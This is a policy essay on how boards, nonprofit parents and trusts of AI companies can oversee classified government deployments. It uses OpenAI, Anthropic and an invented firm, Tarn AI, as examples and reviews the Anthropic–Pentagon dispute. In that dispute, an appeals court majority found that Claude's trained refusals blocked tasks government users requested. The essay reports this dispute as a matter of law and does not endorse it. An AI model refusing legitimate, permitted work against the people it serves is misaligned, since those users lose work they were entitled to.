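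OpenAI probably has no veto over lawful operations either, judging by Mulligan's account of the Pentagon's position. The two deals reportedly differ in who controls the safeguards.

A company that controls its safeguards won't necessarily keep them strict. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Nine days later, OpenAI criticized unnamed competitors for reducing their safeguards. The February deal covered a different network, and Axios doesn't list which safeguards the companies had lifted. But "full discretion" lets a company loosen its safeguards, so a board should also ask who inside the company may do that.

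Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost its place on the classified networks in the resulting dispute. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had offered some of the company's wording, but that Anthropic feared officials would set the limits aside when they thought it necessary. A contractual ban gives a company's lawyers grounds to object, but someone has to notice the violation first. Anthropic's staff would have found this difficult, since Claude reached classified users largely through Palantir.

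| Company | Permitted use | Who controls the safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | OpenAI, by its own account | Clauses it published and a partly redacted contract |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose; "should not" clause on surveillance and weapons | Google, but it adjusts settings on request | Press reports |
| xAI | Terms for classified use not public | Not public | Press reports that a deal exists |
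| Anthropic | Sought bans on two uses | Not public | Company statements and press reports |

### Who decides under the safety frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks mostly leave deployment decisions to executives, with safety staff advising them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior safety staff reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left it to a corporate governance body, which could approve deployment only if it found the safety case adequate.

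None of these 2025 texts created a separate procedure for classified or government-only models, but two had provisions that could apply. OpenAI's framework called for a new review after a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model. Safety staff could argue that a move to a classified network is such a change, because they can no longer see most of the requests. Anthropic's policy allowed versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equal assurance. An intelligence agency might well qualify, but someone at the company would still have to examine those other controls.

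A company could remove the doubt by stating in its framework that every version it supplies to an agency is a separate deployment. It should then count how many of its deployment reviewers have clearances. If only one member of a seven-person review group has access to the project, the group's recommendation is really that person's opinion. The same would be true of the internal control teams that companies promised in the White House Accord.

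### From the researcher to someone who can act

The simplest escalation route is a short list of named people who all have access to the project. At Tarn, the researcher would report a serious fault to a cleared safety lead, who would take it to the executive with the authority to stop the deployment. If the executive didn't answer within 48 hours, the report would go to the two directors who have access. Each person on the list needs a deputy in case they can't be reached.

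That makes five people before any deputies, and an agency may grant only three places. If so, Tarn should give up the safety lead's place and keep the researcher, the executive and one director. A manager between the researcher and the person who decides makes the work easier, but the researcher can do without one as long as she can reach that person directly.

A member of the safety staff can't effectively raise a concern about a classified project if her manager doesn't have access to it and she has no way to go around him. She can tell him only that she is worried about a project she can't describe, so he can't judge whether she is right. If the project is unacknowledged, she can't even tell him that it exists. She could go to the agency's program manager, but that official wants the work to continue. Even the chief executive may not have access to the project.

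Tarn could avoid some of this with a form that carries almost no information. The researcher would enter the project's code letter, a severity from 1 to 3 and the requested action. The agency would confirm in advance that such a form is unclassified. The uncleared head of safety could then follow a rule agreed between Tarn and the agency, for example that if the severity is 3, staff must return the model to its last tested version until someone with access has reviewed the fault. She would check that people followed the procedure, without having to judge the researcher's evidence. The cleared committee would also get a copy of the form so that nobody could quietly drop the matter.

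The form wouldn't work for an unacknowledged program, because sending one would reveal that a program exists. A researcher could also misuse the form or panic, but an occasional unnecessary return to an older version seems tolerable.

She will sometimes need technical help from colleagues without access. She can't show them the smuggling reports, but she could invent 50 ships with similar names and see whether the model confuses those as well. If it does, uncleared engineers can use them to look for the cause. The security officer would have to check that the example doesn't give away the mission. This won't work for every fault, but it would let most of the safety team help.

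When a safety employee works on a classified project, another cleared member of the safety team should write the appraisal used to decide her pay and promotion. A manager who can't see her work may conclude that she has done little all year, and the executive who can see it may resent her objections.

### Yahoo's email scanner

Yahoo's security staff found out about a secret government project by accident in 2015. *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), a Reuters story republished by Fortune, cited two former employees and a third person in reporting that Yahoo had received a classified order to search all its customers' incoming email for a particular set of characters. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell did not involve the security team when they asked the email engineers to write a program that would copy matching messages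 and store them for the government to collect.

The security team discovered the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and thought hackers had broken in. According to the Reuters sources, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorized it. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

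A former employee gave more detail in The Intercept's *Government Spy Program Could Have Given a Hacker Access to All Email* (2016). The security team had followed its usual procedure, opening a complaint and giving the responsible engineers 24 to 48 hours to fix the problem. The complaint then disappeared from Yahoo's tracking system, and the employee assumed someone had deleted it. Some members of the team learned the truth months after the installation, when they could no longer change the program.

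Parts of this account are disputed. Government officials told the New York Times that Yahoo had only modified an existing filter for malware and child pornography. The former employee replied that the security team would never have noticed such a change. A commentary in Fortune (2016) challenged the claim that Stamos resigned over the program. All the insiders were anonymous, and the two outlets may have relied on some of the same people. Their accounts agree that the security team had no part in the decision and mistook the program for an attack.

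Yahoo's security team had the skill to find the program and, for ordinary faults, the authority to demand a fix within two days. But it lacked access, so nobody with the right expertise checked the program before it went live. Yahoo could have had one cleared security engineer check how the program stored messages, without telling her which characters the government was looking for. Yahoo was responding to a legal order that its executives thought they couldn't defeat, so an AI company negotiating a voluntary contract has much more room to insist on such a check.

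Uncleared safety staff at an AI company might come across signs of a classified program, such as a version of the model that appears on no list or a sudden fall in refusals. The company should forbid anyone to delete a safety complaint. If the cause turns out to be classified, a cleared member of the safety team should examine the problem and record the result on a classified system before closing the complaint. The people who installed the program shouldn't be able to close a complaint about it.

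### Release decisions and secret thresholds

Classified information can also be relevant to a model the company plans to sell to the public. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, told officials to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

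The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the NSA free to withhold them. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can decline to hand over a model early but can't opt out of the assessment. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the start of August and that the White House refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, Semafor's *View* reported. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*.

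Staff who advise on a release may therefore not know something relevant to their advice. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores but warns that developers without clearances may not. Suppose Tarn's head of safety finds that a new model can break into 3 of 20 practice networks, and Tarn's policy allows an ordinary release if the number is below 5. The NSA, using better methods, gets the model to break into 14 networks of similar difficulty. It shares the result with one of Tarn's cleared researchers, who isn't allowed to pass it on. The head of safety could then approve a release that the researcher has good reason to think is dangerous.

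Tarn could let the cleared researcher give one of three unclassified answers, "release", "restrict" or "hold", and agree to treat "hold" as binding for two weeks. It could also decide in advance to apply stricter safeguards to any model the NSA designates, whatever the reason. This second rule requires no access to classified information, provided the designation itself isn't classified. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified but doesn't address whether the result for a particular model is too.

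Neither rule would help Tarn fix the model, because its engineers wouldn't know which ability had worried the NSA. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a designation while keeping its detailed tests secret. Export controls have long worked this way. For encryption, the government published limits on strength but kept its assessment methods classified. Tarn could likewise ask the NSA for a sentence naming its concern about the model, such as attacks on industrial control systems.

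A decision not to designate a model could also mislead Tarn. Executives might present it as proof that the model is safe, although the process covers only cyber capabilities. The NSA also has its own interests. Semafor's columnist suggests that the arrangement's real value is giving the government a head start, including in offensive cyber operations. The agency might therefore want a capable model for itself and still not object to its release.

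The framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. De Mooy notes that while officials were still writing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in restricted stages over two weeks. After that, executives may treat the NSA's view as an instruction and stop listening to their own staff. Tarn's head of safety should therefore write down her recommendation before the NSA's decision arrives. If executives then overrule her because of a result she isn't allowed to read, the cleared committee can ask to see the result and compare it with her recommendation.

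## What a nonprofit parent or trust can oversee

A foundation or trust that appoints a company's directors has less access to classified work than the board does. The company's facility clearance doesn't give the foundation or trust access, and a director who is read in to a project can't tell the people who appointed her what she learned. The foundation or trust can still influence the work, but mostly through powers it can use without knowing what the work is.

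### Clearing or excluding the parent

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the security agency processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If the agency decides that the parent needs a facility clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. The 2006 edition of the operating manual generally required the parent to be cleared, but let the agency exclude the parent instead. The current text lets the agency decide whether the parent needs a clearance.

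To get a clearance, a foundation or trust would need its own cleared security officials, including at least one employee. Five part-time trustees with no staff would struggle to meet these requirements. The parent would also have to show that it needs classified information for a legitimate government requirement. An agency might accept that claim from a parent company that builds part of the system, but probably not from a charity that wants to protect its mission.

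The regulation also allows a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract or circumstance, which would suit a foundation that wanted to review a single project. However, the customer agency has to request it, explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. An agency has little reason to do that for an overseer it didn't ask for, so the company would have to raise it during negotiations.

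Exclusion is much easier. A parent keeps its shares and votes when it is excluded, but like a director with a veto, it may fail the adverse-effect test in the standard exclusion resolution. A parent that only elects directors can probably pass, but one that can stop a deployment may not, so the parents with the most power to protect a mission are the hardest to exclude.

### Whether trustees count as people with authority over the company

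I think trustees who can elect and remove most of the board would belong on the company's list of key management personnel. They have indirect authority over the company, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen to them. This would be true even if the trustees had never removed anyone, because DCSA also counts unused powers. This is an inference from general wording, not an official ruling on trusts.

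A company could answer that every majority shareholder has this power and that the regulation deals with parents separately, so the agency should clear or exclude the trust as an organization and leave the individual trustees off the company's list. But the 2006 manual defined a parent corporation as one that owns a majority of another's voting securities, and a trust with one special share might not meet that definition. Neither might the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 percent of OpenAI's equity after the company's 2025 restructuring. The current manual, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an "affiliate" by direct or indirect control, which suggests that the agency would consider more than the number of shares.

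The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Key personnel*, lists "regents, or trustees" among the people an organization may exclude by name. This probably means trustees who govern the cleared organization itself, as at a university, so the rule doesn't settle how to treat a separate trust that elects a company's board.

A company with such a trust should ask DCSA for a written answer before it signs a classified contract. The request should set out whom the trust can elect or remove, what notice it receives and whether it can block anything. If the company waits until the trust removes a director, it may have to argue about whether the removal was an "adverse effect" during a dispute over the work.

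### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. One of them gives the foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

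The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. It has the authority to oversee and review OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The committee can also stop the release of a new product, the Inquirer reported, citing the Delaware attorney general's statement.

The committee's authority over processes works well without classified knowledge. For example, the committee could require a tester from outside the project team to examine every model OpenAI adapts for an agency, without knowing what the models are for. Its power to stop a release works for a general model, because if the committee finds the model dangerous and withholds it from everyone, the Pentagon doesn't get it either. That power works badly for a model OpenAI adapts inside a compartment, because the committee may never learn about the release.

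It is also unclear whether installing an existing model on a classified network counts as a "release". The foundation could ask the company's board to confirm in writing that it does, and that each adapted version counts as a new product. Without that confirmation, an executive could say in good faith that the committee had already approved the model when the company released it to the public.

OpenAI also promised in its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that its directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, points out that "safety and security issues" include all actions and decisions of the committee's members. If the committee takes up a classified deployment, directors should therefore not consider the contract's revenue. The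 foundation can hold them to this without seeing classified information, by asking whether the papers for a safety decision included a revenue forecast. But an agency will usually appeal to national security rather than profit, and the rule leaves directors to decide how national security needs fit a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further commitments, including the foundation's access to the company's models and employees. With this access, the foundation could interview cleared safety staff without their managers present. It could ask whether they had enough time for their tests and whether anyone had overruled them, as long as the answers were unclassified. OpenAI might object that the commitment is meant to support the foundation's charitable programs, since it appears alongside "operational and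 programmatic support". The foundation should settle with OpenAI whether the commitment covers such interviews before it needs one.

Delaware also required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The critics' site *OpenAI Report Card* counts two such directors out of 11. They are Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026. The other nine sit on both boards. In unclassified matters, this overlap lets the foundation know what the company's board knows, but it also means that most of the foundation's directors are checking their own decisions.

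A person on both boards who gets access to a classified project through the company is not allowed to describe it to the foundation. Kolter and Christiano are the most independent overseers, but they aren't company directors, so DCSA lacks its usual reason to process them for clearances. The restructuring terms let Kolter observe the company's board meetings, but an observer has no more right to classified information than an uncleared director.

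OpenAI could engage Kolter as a consultant and then sponsor his clearance. The operating manual defines a consultant as a person under contract who gives a contractor professional or technical help in a role requiring access. But the company would also be paying him and defining his task, which is awkward because he is supposed to be independent of it. The foundation could reduce the problem by writing the task itself and requiring the company to get its consent before ending the contract.

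Paul Nakasone, a committee member at the time of the restructuring, knew classified work very well. He is a retired Army general who directed the National Security Agency until 2024. His career doesn't show that he holds a clearance now, since a clearance normally requires a current sponsor, let alone that he has access to any OpenAI project. Having a former NSA director on the committee could help it ask better questions, but it also raises a concern that boards of defense contractors face, that a member may be too close to the customer.

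Some critics think all these powers are mostly nominal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. A foundation can use its influence privately, so a lack of public confrontations isn't proof that it has none. But I expect a foundation that has never stopped an ordinary product to be even more reluctant to stop a secret one, where it has less evidence and the customer is the government.

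Outsiders can make up for some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the attorney general called a loss of control of its AI systems, and OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators. The evaluators will study training runs, alignment tests and monitoring inside the company. The foundation could use their reports to check what management tells it about the base models OpenAI adapts for agencies. ITPro's description of the evaluators' assignments doesn't mention classified deployments.

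### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has less direct power than OpenAI's committee. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the trust holds Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and these sources don't describe any power to stop a model's release.

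The trust also can't secure a board majority on its own. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the founders wanted a classified contract and the trustees didn't, the trust could replace its three directors and still lose the vote four to three.

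The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it presented as a safeguard for an experimental structure. So trustees who block something popular with the founders and staff can't assume they will keep the power to do so.

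Trustees can also weaken their own position by leaving a board seat empty. Before the listing, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since May 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). With the other six directors split evenly, the chief executive could break a tie. A vacancy would matter even more on a board with classified work, because a new director needs a clearance before she can oversee any of it.

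In July 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, as a trustee alongside Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The amended prospectus still envisages five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. When the existing trustees chose him, the trust's chair cited his "extensive national security experience", according to Anthropic. Cuéllar is a former California Supreme Court justice, and the chair praised his background in law and international affairs in Anthropic's announcement of his appointment. Their experience doesn't establish that either man has a current clearance.

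The trust's most useful power over classified work may be its right to advance notice. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Installing a model on servers that an agency controls might count as such a transfer, while running it in Anthropic's own cloud probably would not. The trustees would want the charter to state which government installations require notice. They would also need notice before the company accepts work on an unacknowledged program, because afterwards it might not be allowed to admit that a transfer had happened.

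Once notified, the trust can talk to the directors it chose. According to loops, these include Vas Narasimhan and, by inference, Chris Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees could ask both to confirm that no model goes to an agency without a review. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, although the new directors might know less about the work.

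Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal with long-range issues and not to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Executives could describe another government contract as ordinary commerce. To prevent that, the trustees and the board could agree in advance to treat the company's first compartmented project, or the first model it adapts for an agency, as a long-range issue, whatever the contract is worth.

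The trustees can also comment publicly, because Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. They could use it to disclose how much of the company's acknowledged classified work they had received reports on. Even disclosing that they had received none would inform investors and the public, and would give the company a reason to send them a report the following year.

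The table compares what each body can do without access to classified information.

| Power | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Does it work without classified knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | All company directors | Three directly; a seventh with the nominating committee's consent | Yes, but it can't judge how they handled a secret objection |
| Getting unclassified reports | Through the safety committee's right to review | Through its directors, plus notice of some actions | Yes, if the agency has approved the contents |
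| Reviewing company-wide safety practices | Yes | Only by advising the board and choosing directors | Yes |
| Stopping a release | Yes, through the safety committee | No direct power | For general models; not for a version it hasn't heard of |
| Judging a classified use or an adapted model | Only through people with access | Only through people with access | No |

### Foreign owners and their American subsidiaries

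The Pentagon has long dealt with cleared companies whose owners are not allowed to know about the companies' classified work. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, has an American subsidiary that performs highly classified work. The rules on foreign ownership, in § 117.11 of the operating manual, allow this if the parties sign an agreement that limits the owner's influence.

Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps its shares, and its representatives, called inside directors, sit on the subsidiary's board. They can vote on ordinary business but have no access to classified information. The board must also have outside directors, who are US citizens with clearances and normally have no previous connection to either company. The government approves the outside directors, who must outnumber the inside directors. For Top Secret or compartmented information, the government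 may also have to determine that giving the company access serves the national interest.

Under a proxy agreement, the parent gives up almost all control of the company. It hands its voting rights to proxy holders, usually three cleared US citizens, who all join the board and run the company independently. The parent still receives the profits and can keep the right to approve a few decisions, such as selling most of the company's assets, mortgaging them, merging, dissolving the company or filing for bankruptcy. Because the parent gives up so much control, the company faces no special limits on the classified work it can do.

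Both agreements require the subsidiary's board to have a permanent government security committee, made up of the outside directors or proxy holders and any officers on the board who have clearances. The committee makes sure that the company protects classified and export-controlled information, and the facility security officer advises it. It exists largely to keep information away from the owner, whereas the cleared committees at Lockheed Martin and Cubic review a program's cost and strategy for their own boards.

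That purpose is the main reason not to copy these agreements for an AI company. The Pentagon treats the foreign parent as the danger and wants outside directors who will resist it. A foundation or trust with a safety mission exists to interfere when the company is about to do something harmful. If OpenAI's foundation signed a proxy agreement, it would have to give up its power to replace directors over a safety dispute, and that power is one of the main reasons for the foundation to control the company.

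The list of reserved decisions is more useful because it shows that the government will accept a veto from an owner who knows nothing about the classified work, as long as the owner can decide on unclassified grounds. But these vetoes mostly block changes to the company. A foreign parent can stop its subsidiary from merging, but it can't order the subsidiary to stop work on an existing contract.

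A mission-protecting parent could therefore ask for vetoes of the same kind. For example, the company might need the parent's approval for its first compartmented project, any transfer of a model to servers the company doesn't control, or any contract that hands the safeguards to an agency. A refusal wouldn't affect existing contracts, so DCSA should find such vetoes easier to accept than a power to switch off a working model. The parent could use them to protect the public without access to secrets, just as a foreign owner can use its vetoes to protect its investment.

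### Universities that run weapons laboratories

The University of California has managed Los Alamos since 1943 and Livermore since it opened in 1952. It ran both laboratories alone at first, but now runs them through companies it owns with partners, since 2006 at Los Alamos and 2007 at Livermore. Its governing board, the Regents, excludes most of its members from classified information and relies on a few cleared officials. Other universities with classified contracts do much the same. In a typical resolution, the board names a small group of cleared officers, gives them its duties for protecting classified information, and excludes everyone else by name.

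The university is a closer comparison than a foreign arms company. The government wanted it involved, partly for its scientific independence, and did not see it as a threat. The regents also kept the largest decision, which was whether to keep running the laboratory. In 2005, when the Energy Department put the Los Alamos contract out to bid, they voted to compete for it. They could have chosen to give up the laboratory without learning how any weapon worked.

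The university could also intervene in the laboratory's management without using classified information. In November 2002, Los Alamos fired two investigators, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, who had been looking into theft and fraud there. After Congress and the press took an interest, the university rehired both men in January 2003, and the laboratory's director resigned. Anyone could read most of the evidence, which concerned missing property and purchases. I find it encouraging that an uncleared parent could do this, but the university acted only after the firings had become a public scandal. If the investigators had been complaining about a compartmented project, the press would probably never have heard from them.

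The university's cleared officials were also mostly executives who ran or supervised the work. They could assure the regents that the laboratory was protecting its secrets, but they were badly placed to tell the regents that the university should give up the contract. A foundation or trust that copies this arrangement should rely on someone who doesn't manage the work, and should choose that person itself.

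### How Tarn's trust could use its directors

Tarn AI, the invented company, already has people who could do this. The trust elects five of Tarn's nine directors. Two of those five, the chair of the safety committee and the former defense official, are read in to the special access program for which Tarn adapted a model. The trust's own five trustees have no clearances, so suppose that DCSA has agreed to exclude the trust.

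The trustees could send both directors the same questions every quarter, after the agency has confirmed that a yes or no to each is unclassified:

- Have you seen test results for the version now in use?
- Have you spoken to the safety staff without a manager present?
- Is the use still within the unclassified description that the board approved?
- Would you vote to renew the contract today?

Suppose both directors answer yes to every question in June, but in September the safety chair answers no to the last two while the former official still answers yes. The trustees don't know what happened, but they can see that two people with the same access disagree about whether the agency has gone beyond what the board approved. They can ask the full board to postpone any expansion of the contract until the cleared committee addresses the disagreement. Without the questions, they might have received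 only a joint report that the committee "continues to monitor the program" and not learned that the directors disagreed.

The agency may refuse to approve these questions, since a change from yes to no reveals that something has happened. Tarn could offer to ask them once a year, or to combine the answers for several projects. The trustees would learn less from combined answers, but a no would still give them a reason to question the directors' other reports. The questions won't work at all for an unacknowledged program.

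Removing a director is riskier. If the trustees vote the former official off the board, the program loses one of its two overseers. His replacement might wait months for a clearance and then longer for approval to access the program, which the agency could refuse. The trustees would also be choosing between two people based on yes-or-no answers, so they might remove the former official even though he was right.

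The trust could have the company clear another director it has chosen before there is a dispute, so that a replacement has to wait only for access to the program. Tarn's two-member subcommittee can't meet unless both members are present, so its charter should cover what happens when one seat is empty. Tarn could let the remaining director keep the power to suspend delivery, and it could prohibit delivery of any new version until a second director chosen by the trust is read in. The agency could keep using the version it already had, but management would have a reason to help the replacement get access quickly, because it couldn't send an upgrade until then.

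## When the company and the agency disagree

A director or safety researcher with access to a classified deployment may conclude that the deployment should end. The company can then try to renegotiate, let the contract expire, suspend the service or terminate the contract early. The government has four main ways to respond, and in 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic and threatened a third.

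### Four ways to act on an objection

Suppose two directors of the fictional company Tarn AI have access to its special access program and agree that the adapted model is too unreliable for the agency's purpose. Their mildest option is to ask for new terms, such as a narrower use or more tests before the next delivery.

How they word the request could matter later. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that Anthropic had sought any control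 over operations beyond its usage policy. Tarn should still propose limits that officials can apply themselves, without calling anyone during an operation.

Letting the contract expire is the legally safest option, because Tarn doesn't have to prove anything or reveal why it is leaving. The agency can look for another supplier, but if no other company has a comparable model, the agency may try to compel Tarn to continue.

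Suspending the service is riskier, since officials may be relying on the model. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the contractor to keep working while the two sides argue. If Tarn stopped anyway, the agency could terminate the contract for default and charge Tarn the extra cost of a replacement. The Pentagon makes many of its AI deals through Other Transaction Agreements, which don't automatically include that clause, so Tarn could negotiate a right to suspend. Tarn would also need the technical means to suspend service, which Anthropic lacked once Claude was running on a Pentagon system. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model there, and the government did not dispute this in court.

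The government can end most of its contracts whenever it wants. Suppliers rarely have the same right, and OpenAI claims a right to terminate only if the government violates the terms. Tarn could ask for the right to leave on notice without giving a reason, but the notice period would have to give the agency realistic time to switch. On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. When that period ended at the start of September, the classified part of the move was unfinished.

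### How the government can respond

| Response | Effect on the company | Used against an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Loses that work | Yes, against Anthropic |
| Excluding the supplier | Loses the agency's business, and contractors can't use its products in their work for the agency | Yes, against Anthropic, under two laws |
| Withdrawing clearances | Loses access to classified work, or loses particular overseers | No public case, but the government did it to a cybersecurity company, SentinelOne |
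| Compelling performance | Must supply the government or face prosecution | Threatened against Anthropic, but not used |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and to put them ahead of other work. The Pentagon routinely claims priority for its orders under the Act. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but I know of no case in which the government used it to make a company remove limits from a model.

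The government could more easily defend an order for a model that Tarn already sells than an order to retrain one. Federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Tarn could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that it doesn't supply models without refusals. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery. Tarn's second argument would be much weaker if it had already adapted a model for another agency.

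No court has settled these questions for AI models. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so Tarn's executives would personally risk prosecution by relying on their own reading of the Act. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act's powers, so Tarn's lawyers should check which are in force.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in the fall of 2025, over a plan to offer Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under limits that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

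Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave Michael largely practical reasons. He said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on January 9 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

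On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

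President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

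Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael still emailed Amodei new contract language on March 4 and told him "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

On March 9, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

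On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic was not an adversary. She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had not first given the company a proper chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

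The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

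The majority relied on evidence that Claude's trained restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also relied on a dispute about whether Anthropic's limits barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

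Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

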